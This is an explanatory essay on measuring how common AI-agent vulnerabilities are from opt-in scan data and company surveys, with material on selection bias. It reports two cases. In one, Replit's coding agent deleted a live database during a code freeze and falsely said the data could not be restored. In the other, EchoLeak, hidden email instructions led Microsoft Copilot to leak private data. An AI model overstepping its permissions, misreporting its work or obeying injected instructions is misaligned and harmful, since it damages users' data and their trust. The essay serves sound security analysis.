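# Estimating how common AI agent vulnerabilities are from opt-in and self-selected reports

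## What is counted when an agent is called vulnerable?

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, reading data and taking actions with some delegated authority. A chatbot can draft an email, but an agent can also search the mailbox, send the reply and delete the thread. Security companies and researchers publish the percentage of agents, or parts of agents, that have weaknesses an attacker could use. Most of the underlying data come from people who chose to run a security scan or report a failure. How much these data can show about all deployed agents, including those nobody scanned, depends first on what each percentage counts.

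### The parts of an agent, and what a scanner does with them

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act at its own discretion. Users commonly extend such systems with MCP servers and skills.

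An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. A server might offer a function that queries a database, with a short description that the model reads when it decides what to call. Whoever writes that description can influence the model, so under the protocol's specification, implementers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they trust the server.

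A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular task. In the open format that the Agent Skills site documents, each skill is a folder, and the agent loads only its name and description at startup. The agent reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and may then run the bundled code. A skill can therefore be installed for months without the agent reading its full instructions.

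An agent's model receives the user's request together with the contents of any emails or web pages the agent opens. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. The amount of damage depends on the rest of the setup. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, locates the danger in systems that combine access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a channel through which data can leave. Two components that are harmless separately can meet these conditions when a user installs both.

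A scanner is a program that looks for such weaknesses automatically. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, searches a machine's configuration files for agents, MCP servers and skills. It starts the servers to retrieve their tool descriptions, then checks the components for problems such as hidden instructions or malware written in natural language. Starting a server runs whatever command the configuration file contains, so in interactive use the program asks for consent before starting each one and does not start those the user declines. Snyk advises users to decline anything unfamiliar or suspicious, so a finished scan may have skipped the servers that worried the user most.

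Agent Scan produces a list of findings by analysing components, without anyone carrying out an attack. Each finding is an alert that may or may not correspond to a real weakness.

### Two failures of 2025

In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on Lemkin's posts, the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion came during a "code freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. No attacker took part. The agent also produced a message that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin later recovered it by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases.

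Even in this well-documented case, records differ on the harm. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists permanent data loss as a reason for the classification. Perhaps the entry draws on the earliest reports, from before the data was recovered.

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams. An attacker could extract private data from Copilot by sending its user an email with hidden instructions, and the user did not have to click on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw and that Aim held back its research until then. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's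 default configuration had left most organisations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer.

Microsoft likewise reported no exploitation in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, includes an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA made three days after publication, which lists exploitation as "none". This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because the attack concealed where the instructions had come from and a victim would have had little to notice or report. Microsoft was best placed to look for traces because it runs the service, but it also had an interest in finding none.

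*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public disclosures, contrasts Replit's agent, which caused real data loss, with EchoLeak, which showed that an attack was feasible. It classes EchoLeak as demonstrated only, although a paper about EchoLeak has the term "real-world" in its title.

### From a finding to harm

A published percentage about agents may refer to any of four quantities:

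- A **finding** is a scanner's alert, right or wrong.
- An **exploitable vulnerability** is a weakness that someone has shown, or could show, to cause an unwanted effect in a real configuration.
- An **exploitation attempt** is an actual try against somebody else's system, successful or not.
- **Realised harm** is a consequence that a real party suffered.

To tell whether a scanner's finding is a vulnerability, one has to know how the agent is configured. A suspicious sentence in a tool description matters a great deal if the agent can read the company's files and send messages outside it, and perhaps not at all if it can do neither. The scanner may also have flagged a harmless sentence.

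Attackers may try to exploit only a small share of known vulnerabilities. CISA's guidance to *BOD 22-01*, a directive on patching for US federal agencies, put the share that attackers had used at less than 4%, based on data going back to 2019. That figure is old and concerns ordinary software, so it gives no estimate for agents, and it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. It still shows how misleading it can be to treat a count of weaknesses as a count of attacks. SecurityWeek reported that CISA counts a failed attempt as exploitation, even against a decoy system, but doesn't count scanning, proofs of concept or exploit research. The public record on EchoLeak contains no exploitation under that rule.

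However, an agent can cause harm without anyone attacking it. The Replit agent went wrong by itself during a task its user had given it. NIST distinguishes adversarial attacks from the risk that an uncompromised model may still threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an incident is an event in which an agent failure caused or nearly caused harm to a real party, then incidents include more than successful attacks. Replit's deletion was an incident by this definition, but EchoLeak was not, as far as anyone has documented.

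A scan of developers' machines would probably miss both events. Microsoft hosts Copilot on its own servers, and the problem at Replit was that an agent doing development work could write to a live database. Neither product is on Snyk's list of agents that its program discovers. A rise or fall in findings on laptops would therefore be weak evidence about failures like these.

Anyone who publishes the share of agents with a critical vulnerability has to choose whose severity scores to use. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, which is "critical", while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is "high". GCVE lists the breakdowns of both scores, which differ on whether the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component and whether it lets the attacker alter data.

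### The same facts in different units

Suppose ten organisations each have ten developer machines, and every machine has ten installed components, meaning MCP servers or skills. The 1,000 installations are copies of 250 distinct components. One skill among the 250 has an exploitable flaw, and twenty developers in eight of the organisations have installed it. Agents on the 100 machines make 100,000 runs a month and load the flawed skill in 500 of them. These numbers are invented.

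| Unit | With the flaw | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct component | 1 | 250 | 0.4% |
| Installed component | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Developer machine | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Organisation | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Agent run in a month | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

Every row is correct. The 0.4% is useful to a maintainer of a public skill registry, and the 80% is relevant to a security officer wondering whether the problem has reached the company. But a reader who sees "80%" without its unit may wrongly conclude that four in five agents are open to attack.

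Larger units give larger percentages because they contain more components that could be flawed. If each installed component has a flaw with probability p, independently of the others, then a machine with k components has at least one flaw with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2%, that probability is about 18% for a machine with ten components and 45% for one with thirty. In practice, flaws are rarely independent. If the twenty flawed installations had been different components concentrated on two machines in one organisation, 2% of installed components would still be flawed, but only 2% of machines and 10% of organisations would be affected.

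The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (February 2026) reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally good, each would have roughly a 7% chance of success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so this conversion is rough, but the same experiment could be reported as a success rate of about 50% or about 7%, depending on whether attackers or attempts are counted.

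Incident records can be counted in several units. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page lists the deletion as one incident with five reports. Kumar and colleagues count registry records, so an event gets one record whether it had one victim or thousands. The July deletion could therefore be counted as one incident, five reports or more than 1,190 affected companies.

### Rates, and the people missing from them

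Prevalence is the share of a stated population that has a condition at a stated time. Incidence is the number of new events per unit of exposure, such as an agent run or a month of use. Both need a denominator and a target population. The denominator is the count of everything that could have had the condition. The target population is the full set of agents, users or components that the claim is about.

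EchoLeak shows how far the prevalence of a flaw can differ from the incidence of documented harm. If Gruss was right about the default configuration, more than half of the organisations using Copilot had the flaw in early 2025. Almost none had it once Microsoft had finished fixing it on its own servers. The incidence of documented harm was zero throughout. Replit's deletion is a single event, and calculating a rate would require the number of runs in which a Replit agent could write to a live database, which Replit would have to supply.

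Prevalence also depends on how long a weakness lasts. In a steady state, the ratio of flawed to sound installations equals the rate at which sound ones acquire the flaw, multiplied by the average time until repair. In a hypothetical case where 1% of sound installations acquire a flaw each month and repair takes five months, just under 5% have it at any moment. If repair takes a week, the figure drops to about 0.2%. When a survey finds twice the prevalence of an earlier one, the cause may therefore be slower patching, even if new flaws are no more frequent.

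Even the denominator of a prevalence estimate is hard to establish for agents. In January 2026, NIST was asking the public whether agents were widely deployed on the open internet and how to track the volume of their traffic over time.

The larger difficulty is that the data describe the people who scanned and shared their results, while the question concerns everyone. Let s be the share of all machines whose owners did both. Then

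prevalence among all machines = s × (prevalence among those machines) + (1 − s) × (prevalence among the rest).

Overall prevalence is a weighted sum of the prevalence among machines whose owners scan and share the results and the prevalence among all other machines. Scan data can be used to estimate only the first, and only after someone has worked out how many of the findings are real. If the owners of one machine in a hundred scan and share, the unmeasured prevalence carries 99% of the weight. Collecting more scans from the same sort of volunteer reduces the random error in the first prevalence but leaves the second almost as uncertain as before.

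## Who ends up in an opt-in scan dataset?

In June 2026, Snyk published *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk*. It uses telemetry, which is data that software collects and sends back to its maker. Each environment is a developer's machine with its AI coding tools and whatever those tools connect to. Snyk found that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server installed. Of those, 1 in 7 had at least one security finding and 1 in 12 had a high or critical one.

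### Different denominators

The figures for findings exclude the half of the developers who had no MCP server. Snyk (2026) reported a sample of nearly 9,700 environments in a press release the same day, so a rough conversion is possible.

| Condition | Published share | Denominator | Approximate number | Share of all scanned developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one MCP server | 50.8% | All scanned developers | 4,900 | 51% |
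| At least one finding | 1 in 7 | Developers with an MCP server | 700 | 7% |
| At least one high or critical finding | 1 in 12 | Developers with an MCP server | 410 | 4% |

The last column counts developers without a server as having no findings. Snyk publishes no figure for them, and some may have had a flawed skill, so the true shares could be higher. The opening text of the download page for Snyk's full report, *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026), gives the 1 in 12 figure right after the share of developers with MCP connections. Its denominator appears only further down the page, so a reader could easily take it as 1 in 12 of all developers, about twice the converted share.

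The figures on skills come from a separate analysis of "design partners", companies that were trying out a Snyk product early. At these companies, 22.8% of developers had at least one skill, and those who did had an average of 18. More than 1 in 10 of the skills referred to external dependencies or to instructions hosted elsewhere. Snyk does not give the number of companies or developers.

Snyk also reports 392 confirmed prompt injection findings in tool descriptions and 98 confirmed malicious code patterns in skill files, but does not explain on these pages how it confirmed them. Neither count tells us what share of developers is affected. The 392 findings could come from one popular server on 392 machines, or from a handful of machines with dozens of findings each.

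### What Snyk leaves out about recruitment

On these public pages, Snyk does not name the scanner, give the dates of the scans or explain how the developers came to be in the sample. The download page mentions both "developers we surveyed" and anonymised telemetry. The developers might have run a free scanner themselves, or their employers might have installed one on every machine. Some were apparently early adopters of the new product. These are different populations, and a mixture of them would be hard to interpret even if Snyk gave the proportions. The number of employers also matters, because a thousand machines set up by one IT department are much less informative than a thousand from separate firms.

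Snyk was clearer about another dataset two months later. The method note in its *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) limits the data to organisations that use Snyk and successfully scanned an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the AI components in their code. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* notes that Snyk doesn't present this as a survey of all enterprises. Of 3,044 customer accounts, 1,004 had an agent framework or an MCP server, which is 33% of all accounts but 46.9% of the 2,142 in which Snyk detected any AI.

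Even here, comparisons over time are risky. The first edition, Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), put agentic adoption at 28.4%, based on just over 500 early adopters of Evo, Snyk's AI security platform. The rise to 33% therefore reflects changes in both behaviour and who was in the data. If the early adopters were keener on agents than Snyk's other customers, adoption among comparable firms grew by more than the two figures suggest.

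Snyk also sells a product, Evo Agentic Development Security, that finds and polices MCP servers and skills, and it released the developer figures on the day it announced that product. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk launches Evo Agentic Development Security to police AI coding agents* (2026) notes that the company used this telemetry to make its case for the product. Snyk chose what to count as high severity and which denominator to put in the headline. It could have used the same data for the headline that 11 in 12 developers with MCP servers had no high or critical finding. Snyk's commercial interest is no reason to think the numbers are false, and a company that didn't sell scanners would be unlikely to have them.

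### Five steps to a scan

People can drop out at every step of the documented procedure for Snyk's Agent Scan. The June sample may or may not have gone through that procedure.

A developer first has to hear of the tool. Snyk promotes it on the product page, *Evo Agent Scan*, with alarming results from the company's ToxicSkills study of public skills. Developers who follow security news, or whose employers are already Snyk customers, are the most likely to see this, while an office worker who uses an agent to sort invoices probably never will.

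The developer then has to create a Snyk account, get an access token, store it where the program can find it, and either download the program or run it through a separate tool called uv. These steps aren't hard for a programmer, but they probably deter most people who were only curious, anyone uncomfortable with a command line, and employees who need permission to sign up with a new supplier.

The scan covers only certain products and certain locations on the machine. For example, the scanner finds skills belonging to the coding agent Amp but not Amp's MCP servers, according to recent Snyk documentation. An Amp user could get a clean result even though the scanner checked none of their servers. Coverage also changes between versions. According to earlier Snyk documentation, the scanner skipped skills unless the user asked for them, whereas the current program includes them by default. Version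 0.6 then replaced the old issue codes with scored risks. A rise in skill findings between two periods could come from either change.

Some scans cover items that are not part of a working setup. Snyk supplies a deliberately vulnerable MCP server for demonstrations and recommends scanning untrusted configurations inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. A developer can also scan a single skill before deciding whether to install it. Unless an analyst removes such scans, a flawed skill that a developer scanned and rejected looks the same in the data as one in daily use.

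Next, the developer approves or declines each local server. This step is fairly new. Santilli complained in *Execute First, Ask Never* that version 0.4.3 started servers without showing the commands or asking for consent. The program now records a declined server without starting it, so the dataset includes the person but not the server's tool descriptions. An analyst can count these servers but cannot tell how many were flawed. Treating them as clean would make the flaw rate too low, and leaving them out would probably do the same, since Snyk tells users to decline suspicious servers. Careless users are more likely to approve everything, and so to have their worst servers analysed.

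Finally, Agent Scan sends skills, tool names and tool descriptions to Snyk for analysis. Newer versions remove secrets such as passwords first, but the description of an internal tool can still reveal what systems a company runs, and a bank or defence contractor may not want to share that. Companies that decline to scan for this reason probably have many private, custom-built components, which may have quite different flaws from public ones.

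Firmis, another scanner for agent components, sends nothing by default. According to Firmis' *Privacy* (2026), an ordinary scan checks components against 209 rules on the user's own machine, and users share telemetry only by adding both `--cloud` and `--contribute` to the command. People who would never upload anything can therefore use Firmis, but its data won't include their scans.

A Firmis user can scan privately, look at the results and then decide whether to run another scan that shares them. With Agent Scan, Snyk receives the descriptions before the user sees the analysis, so a bad result cannot deter the user from sharing that scan. Firmis's more private design therefore makes it easier for users to withhold bad results. Under Firmis Labs' later *Privacy Policy* (2026), shared telemetry includes the number of files scanned and the number of findings at each severity, but no identifiers,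 so five scans of one machine could look like single scans of five machines.

### Which way the bias runs

People who choose to scan their machines are probably more careful in general. They may read a tool's description before installing it, or remove servers they no longer use. If so, scanned machines have fewer flaws than unscanned ones, and the data make agents look safer than they are.

Other people scan because something has gone wrong. A developer whose agent has just deleted some files has more reason than most to run a scanner and a higher chance of finding a problem, which raises the measured vulnerability rate. Publicity about an attack may also bring in nervous people who have hardly anything installed, and they would lower the rate. The mix of these two groups can change from month to month, so a trend in volunteer data may reflect the news as much as any change in agents.

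Heavy users are more likely to know about scanners, and they have more servers that could be flawed. Among the developers with MCP servers in Snyk's sample, the top 1% ran 13 or more at once, and the highest counts were above 80. If each server independently had a 2% chance of a flaw, the hypothetical rate used earlier, a developer with 13 servers would have a 23% chance of at least one flaw, and a developer with 80 would have an 80% chance. Having too many heavy users in the sample would therefore inflate the share of developers with a finding, but under this assumption it would not affect the share of servers with one.

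Companies have good reasons to withhold bad results, since customers, regulators and attackers might be interested in them. This lowers the reported vulnerability rate when companies see their results before deciding whether to share them. A company that expects bad results may also avoid scanning altogether, which even a design like Agent Scan's doesn't prevent.

Users who find a problem often fix it and scan again, so the measured rate depends on which scans the analyst counts. Suppose two of ten developers have a flawed server. Each of those two scans four times, getting a finding on the first three scans and a clean result on the last. The other eight scan once and get a clean result. Counting each person's first scan gives 20% with a finding, counting the latest gives 0%, and counting all 16 scans separately gives 37.5%. To choose between these, an analyst has to know which scans came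 from the same person. An earlier version of Agent Scan attached a persistent anonymous ID for this sort of purpose, but Snyk let users opt out of sending it. Snyk does not state on its public pages how it handled repeat scans in the June figures.

These arguments are plausible, but they don't settle the direction of the bias. The heavy-user effect looks like the strongest influence on the share of developers with at least one finding, because the number of servers varies so widely. If the June sample consisted mainly of volunteers, 1 in 7 is therefore probably too high for all developers with an MCP server. This guess doesn't deserve much weight, because declined servers would tend to make the figure too low, and the scans may not have come mainly from volunteers. If they came mainly from company-wide installations, which Snyk's *Activation and deployment* describes as running every 24 hours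 by default, the data would include light users too, and the selection would be among employers. A company that buys such a product may have unusually good security, or it may have just had a security scare.

### Surveys of companies

Surveys can reach companies that have never run a scanner, and several in 2026 found that half or more of the companies surveyed had experienced trouble with agents. Surveys also have selection problems, and their results depend on what respondents know and what they count as an incident.

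Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an industry analyst firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Mascellino (2026) reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 29% of respondents described a measurable impact on their organisation. According to TechInformed, the 65% also includes the 36% who reported a near miss. The answer option for measurable impact gave data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences as examples. EMA did not break the answers down by type or severity, so a costly leak and a brief interruption would count equally.

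Cequence describes the respondents as decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agentic AI, so the sample excludes small firms and firms with no interest in agents. Cequence does not explain how EMA found the respondents or how many people declined. If the 202 respondents were a random sample, the 65% figure would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. That margin covers only chance, and no formula gives the error from how EMA recruited them. Nearly half of the respondents also lacked an automated, central inventory of their agents. A company without one that reports no out-of-scope action can only mean that it knows of none.

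The results still have some value as counts. If the respondents answered accurately, agents had a measurable impact at about 59 organisations, even if those organisations were unusual.

Gravitee (2026), a company that sells software for managing agents, reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving agents within twelve months. In November, DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) gave Gravitee's new figure as 52%, from 900 senior technology leaders in the UK and US. Much of the drop could come from leaving out suspected incidents rather than from a fall in actual ones, because the later figure, as DIGIT describes it, covers only incidents that firms had experienced.

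The respondents may also have differed. The earlier figure apparently comes from a December 2025 survey, whose method Gravitee describes in *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*. The polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 people, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, in senior technology jobs at banks and at firms with 250 or more employees. Gravitee lists their job titles but doesn't say how Opinion Matters recruited them.

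In the November results, DIGIT reports that 58% of respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, but only 52% had experienced an agent incident in the past year. If both percentages refer to all 900 people, at least 6% reported a revocation but no incident in the past year. Some of the revocations may have been older, or respondents may have understood "incident" differently in the two questions. Financial firms had the highest rate of reported incidents, at 66%, despite having comparatively strong controls. One possible reason is that firms with better monitoring notice more incidents, in which case a high percentage is partly a sign of good security.

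Surveys that report similar percentages do not necessarily confirm each other. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, reports a poll by the software company ServiceNow with the same 88% figure as Gravitee's earlier survey, but ServiceNow's figure covers only incidents that firms had experienced, while Gravitee's also includes suspected ones. Similarly, 65% of respondents in EMA's survey reported agents acting out of scope, and 65% in Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reported agent-related incidents. Similar questions can also produce very different answers. In another survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions, whereas just over a third in EMA's survey knew of no out-of-scope action.

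Recruitment can openly favour worried people. Roval, which sells a governance platform for agents, invited technology and compliance leaders to take an open survey. The invitation appealed to people who had sat in a compliance review wondering whether their agent controls would hold up. A security chief without that worry has less reason to reply.

Even if accurate, the percentage of companies that report an incident would be a poor guide to the risk for individual agents, because large companies run so many. In Gravitee's November survey, 16% of organisations had more than 150 agents. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent independently has a 0.5% chance of an incident in a year. A company running 150 agents would then have a 53% chance of at least one incident, although about 99.5% of agents would have none.

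## How far can self-selection move an estimate?

In Snyk's June data, 1 in 12 developers with an MCP server (8.3%) had a high or critical finding. If those developers had all volunteered their scans, the true share among everyone with an MCP server could be well above or below that. The size of the error would depend on how often people with a finding share their results, compared with people without one.

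### The sharing ratio

Call a developer "affected" if a scan of their machine would produce a high or critical finding, and let p be the share of all developers with MCP servers who are affected. Affected developers share their results at rate a, and unaffected developers at rate b. Out of N developers, the dataset then contains N × p × a affected ones and N × (1 − p) × b unaffected ones. Dividing the number affected by the number unaffected gives the odds of a finding in the shared data:

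odds in shared data = p/(1 − p) × a/b = true odds × sharing ratio.

The sharing ratio, a/b, is the rate at which affected developers share reports divided by the rate at which unaffected developers do. Dividing the observed odds by this ratio gives the true odds. If 1 in 12 developers who share reports is affected, the observed odds are 1 to 11. If affected developers share twice as often as unaffected ones, the true odds are 1 to 22, so 1 in 23 developers is affected, or 4.3%. If they share half as often, the true odds are 2 to 11, so 2 in 13 are affected, or 15.4%.

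| Affected developers share | True share affected, if 8.3% of sharers are |
| --- | --- |
| A tenth as often | 47.6% |
| A fifth as often | 31.3% |
| Half as often | 15.4% |
| Equally often | 8.3% |
| Twice as often | 4.3% |
| Five times as often | 1.8% |
| Ten times as often | 0.9% |

The distortion depends only on the ratio between the two groups' sharing rates. Rates of 2% and 1% distort the estimate exactly as much as rates of 80% and 40%, so higher participation helps only if it brings the ratio closer to one. Nobody can calculate the ratio from the shared data alone, because that data includes only those who shared.

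Medical researchers have sometimes estimated such a ratio by testing both volunteers and randomly invited people. *Impact of Two Different Recruitment Procedures* (Gajda, Kowalska and Zejda, 2021) describes a study of coronavirus antibodies in three Polish cities. The researchers invited a random sample of residents and, when too few came, advertised for volunteers. Of the 4,321 volunteers, 23.5% had IgG antibodies, compared with 11.4% of the 1,167 people from the random sample. If the random group represented the population, people with antibodies were about 2.4 times as likely to volunteer as people without them. One plausible reason is that 33% of volunteers had been in contact with a confirmed case, compared with 12.8% of the random group.

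The ratio of 2.4 is probably too high. About a fifth of the volunteers took the test in December, while over a third of the random group took it in October, so the volunteers had more time to catch the virus. Only 19.5% of the people invited to the random group took part, so that group was partly self-selected too. But Gajda and colleagues also cite two similar comparisons, with infection rates of 3.29% against 1.85% and 13.3% against 6.9%, which give odds ratios of about 1.8 and 2.1.

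None of this gives a ratio for agents, but it makes an error of a factor of two look realistic. Self-selection could also make an estimate too low. *How to detect and reduce potential sources of biases* describes people who avoid an antibody test because they don't want a positive result, and a company might avoid a scan for a similar reason.

### Meng's three factors

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found another way to write the same error, which makes it easier to compare a volunteer dataset with a random sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the difference between a sample average and the population average is always

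error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

- **ρ** is the correlation, across the whole population, between sharing and having the condition. It is positive if affected people share more often and negative if they share less often.
- **f** is the share of the population in the data. The term containing f shrinks to zero as the data approach a full census.
- **σ** is the spread of the condition, meaning its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no condition with prevalence p, it equals √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the population has the condition.

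To prove the formula, let R be 1 for each person who shares and 0 for everyone else, and let X be 1 for each affected person and 0 for everyone else. Prevalence among the sharers is the population average of R × X, divided by f. Subtracting the true prevalence p leaves (average of R × X − f × p)/f, and the numerator is the covariance of R and X. That covariance equals their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ for X. Dividing this product by f gives the formula.

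This is algebra, so it holds for any dataset, however people came to be in it, as long as the recorded values are correct. A scanner that raises false alarms breaks that condition.

In a hypothetical population of a million users, 10% are affected and 1% share their results, giving 10,000 reports. If the correlation between being affected and sharing is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.3, or about 1.5 percentage points, so the reports give a prevalence of 11.5%.

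A random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ/√n. With 400 people, that is 0.3/20, also 1.5 points. The 10,000 reports are therefore about as informative as a random sample of 400. Meng calls this the effective sample size, and it is approximately

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

This formula does not include population size. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election, in which the correlation between answering a large survey and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would also have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

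In the invented case, a correlation of 0.005 means that 1.15% of affected users share and 0.98% of unaffected users do, a sharing ratio of only 1.17. A random sample from a million people would typically have a correlation of about 0.001 by chance. Even if no affected user shared, so that the data showed a prevalence of zero, the correlation would be only about −0.03. Correlations with rare conditions are therefore hard to judge by eye, and the sharing ratio is usually better to discuss.

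By the same method, the 1 in 12 estimate would be about as accurate as one from 26 randomly chosen developers if affected developers shared either twice or half as often as the rest. Snyk's sample had roughly 4,900 developers with an MCP server.

### More reports, same error

If more of the million users share but the sharing ratio stays at 1.17, the reports still give an estimate of 11.5%, apart from random variation, while the usual margin of error shrinks.

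| Reports | 95% interval around 11.5% | Contains the true 10%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9.5% to 13.5% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10.9% to 12.1% | No |
| 100,000 | 11.3% to 11.7% | No |

The confidence interval covers only chance error, which shrinks as reports accumulate, while the error from self-selection stays the same. Meng summarizes the problem as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". With 1,000 reports, the interval includes the true value only because it is wide. With 100,000, it is too narrow to include the true value, and an analyst would be very confident of a wrong answer.

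Election surveys show how large the effect can be. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's method to a 60,000-person study of the 2024 US election, before any weighting for the result. For estimating Trump's vote share, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were as informative as about 19 randomly chosen voters, and the 85 in Vermont were as informative as about 12. The effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state.

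The same respondents gave much better estimates for Kamala Harris than for Trump, with a typical error across states of 5 percentage points rather than 13. Data quality in Meng's sense therefore depends on the question as well as the dataset. People who share agent scans might be quite typical in which operating system they use but very untypical in how many flawed servers they have.

Volunteer data become reliable when they cover nearly everyone. In the invented case, the ratio of 1.17 can persist only until about 87% of users share, because by then every affected user is sharing. Meng compares a dataset covering 80% of a population with a 1% random survey to which 60% respond. The larger dataset is better unless its correlation is more than about 26 times that of the survey. A company that hosts most agents of some type might have that much coverage, but someone who distributes a scanner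 almost certainly doesn't.

### The vaccination surveys of 2021

The true value is usually unknown, so nobody can check how wrong a large survey was. Covid vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected records of doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with those records for January to May 2021.

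| Survey | Typical size | How it found people | Overestimate in mid-May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | A standing panel recruited by post | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% intervals included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Census survey's intervals missed it in almost every wave. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph, but its April estimate was no more accurate than one from fewer than 10 randomly chosen adults. The CDC's records may have been incomplete, but even a 5% error in them would leave the Facebook survey's estimate at least 14 points too high.

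Ipsos recruited from a list of postal addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. The Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and those people were less likely to be vaccinated. This gap can't fully explain the error, because the Census survey adjusted for education and race and its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high.

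Both large surveys invited people at random from the groups they could reach, and self-selection entered when people decided whether to answer. An opt-in scan dataset lacks even the random invitation, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

The Facebook survey's operators objected to an earlier version of this analysis in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but point out that Meng's method attributes the whole error to who responded, although some respondents may have falsely claimed to be vaccinated. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had received the vaccine, whereas Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one possible answer. An unvaccinated person might find that version less awkward. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only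 as a possibility, and it seems unlikely to explain a 17-point gap, but it is a fair criticism of the effective sample size as a measure of selection alone.

They also argue that the survey needed its large sample because its purpose was to detect changes and compare places. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the Facebook survey did in late March.

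A small survey can also be inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, the international version of the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points. A survey about a tenth of its size, with a designed sample, was still 14 points too high.

### When a trend can be trusted

If the sharing ratio stays constant, it multiplies the odds by the same factor in every period, so dividing one period's odds by another's cancels it out. Suppose the ratio is 2 and true prevalence rises from 5% to 10%. Prevalence in the shared data then rises from 9.5% to 18.2%. The shared data give the right direction and the right growth in the odds, a factor of 2.1, but they overstate the increase in percentage points, at 8.7 instead of 5.

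However, the sharing ratio can change even when nobody becomes more or less willing to share. Reinhart and Tibshirani show this with a population split into two equal groups. People in the keen group are always twice as likely to be vaccinated as people in the reluctant group, and always four times as likely to answer a survey. When 15% of the population has been vaccinated, the survey estimate is 18%, and when 60% has been, it is 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12 because the unvaccinated are increasingly people from the reluctant group, who rarely answer. The sharing ratio rises from about 1.2 to 1.7.

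Something similar could happen with agents. If a flawed skill spreads mainly among enthusiasts, who also scan more than other people, the scan data would exaggerate its growth even if the same people kept scanning.

A publicised attack is more dangerous for a trend because it can change the mix of sharers within days. Suppose true prevalence is 8% and affected users share as often as everyone else, so the data also show 8%. After news of an attack, some users remove the flawed component and true prevalence falls to 5%. But affected users who have noticed something odd are now twice as likely as the rest to scan and share their results. The data rise to 9.5%, and an analyst reports that the problem is getting worse. If the news had instead attracted mainly anxious people with almost nothing installed, so that affected users shared half as often as the rest, the data would have fallen to 2.6%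 and exaggerated the improvement. These figures are invented, but the formula allows either outcome, and both would look like real changes on a graph of the monthly percentages.

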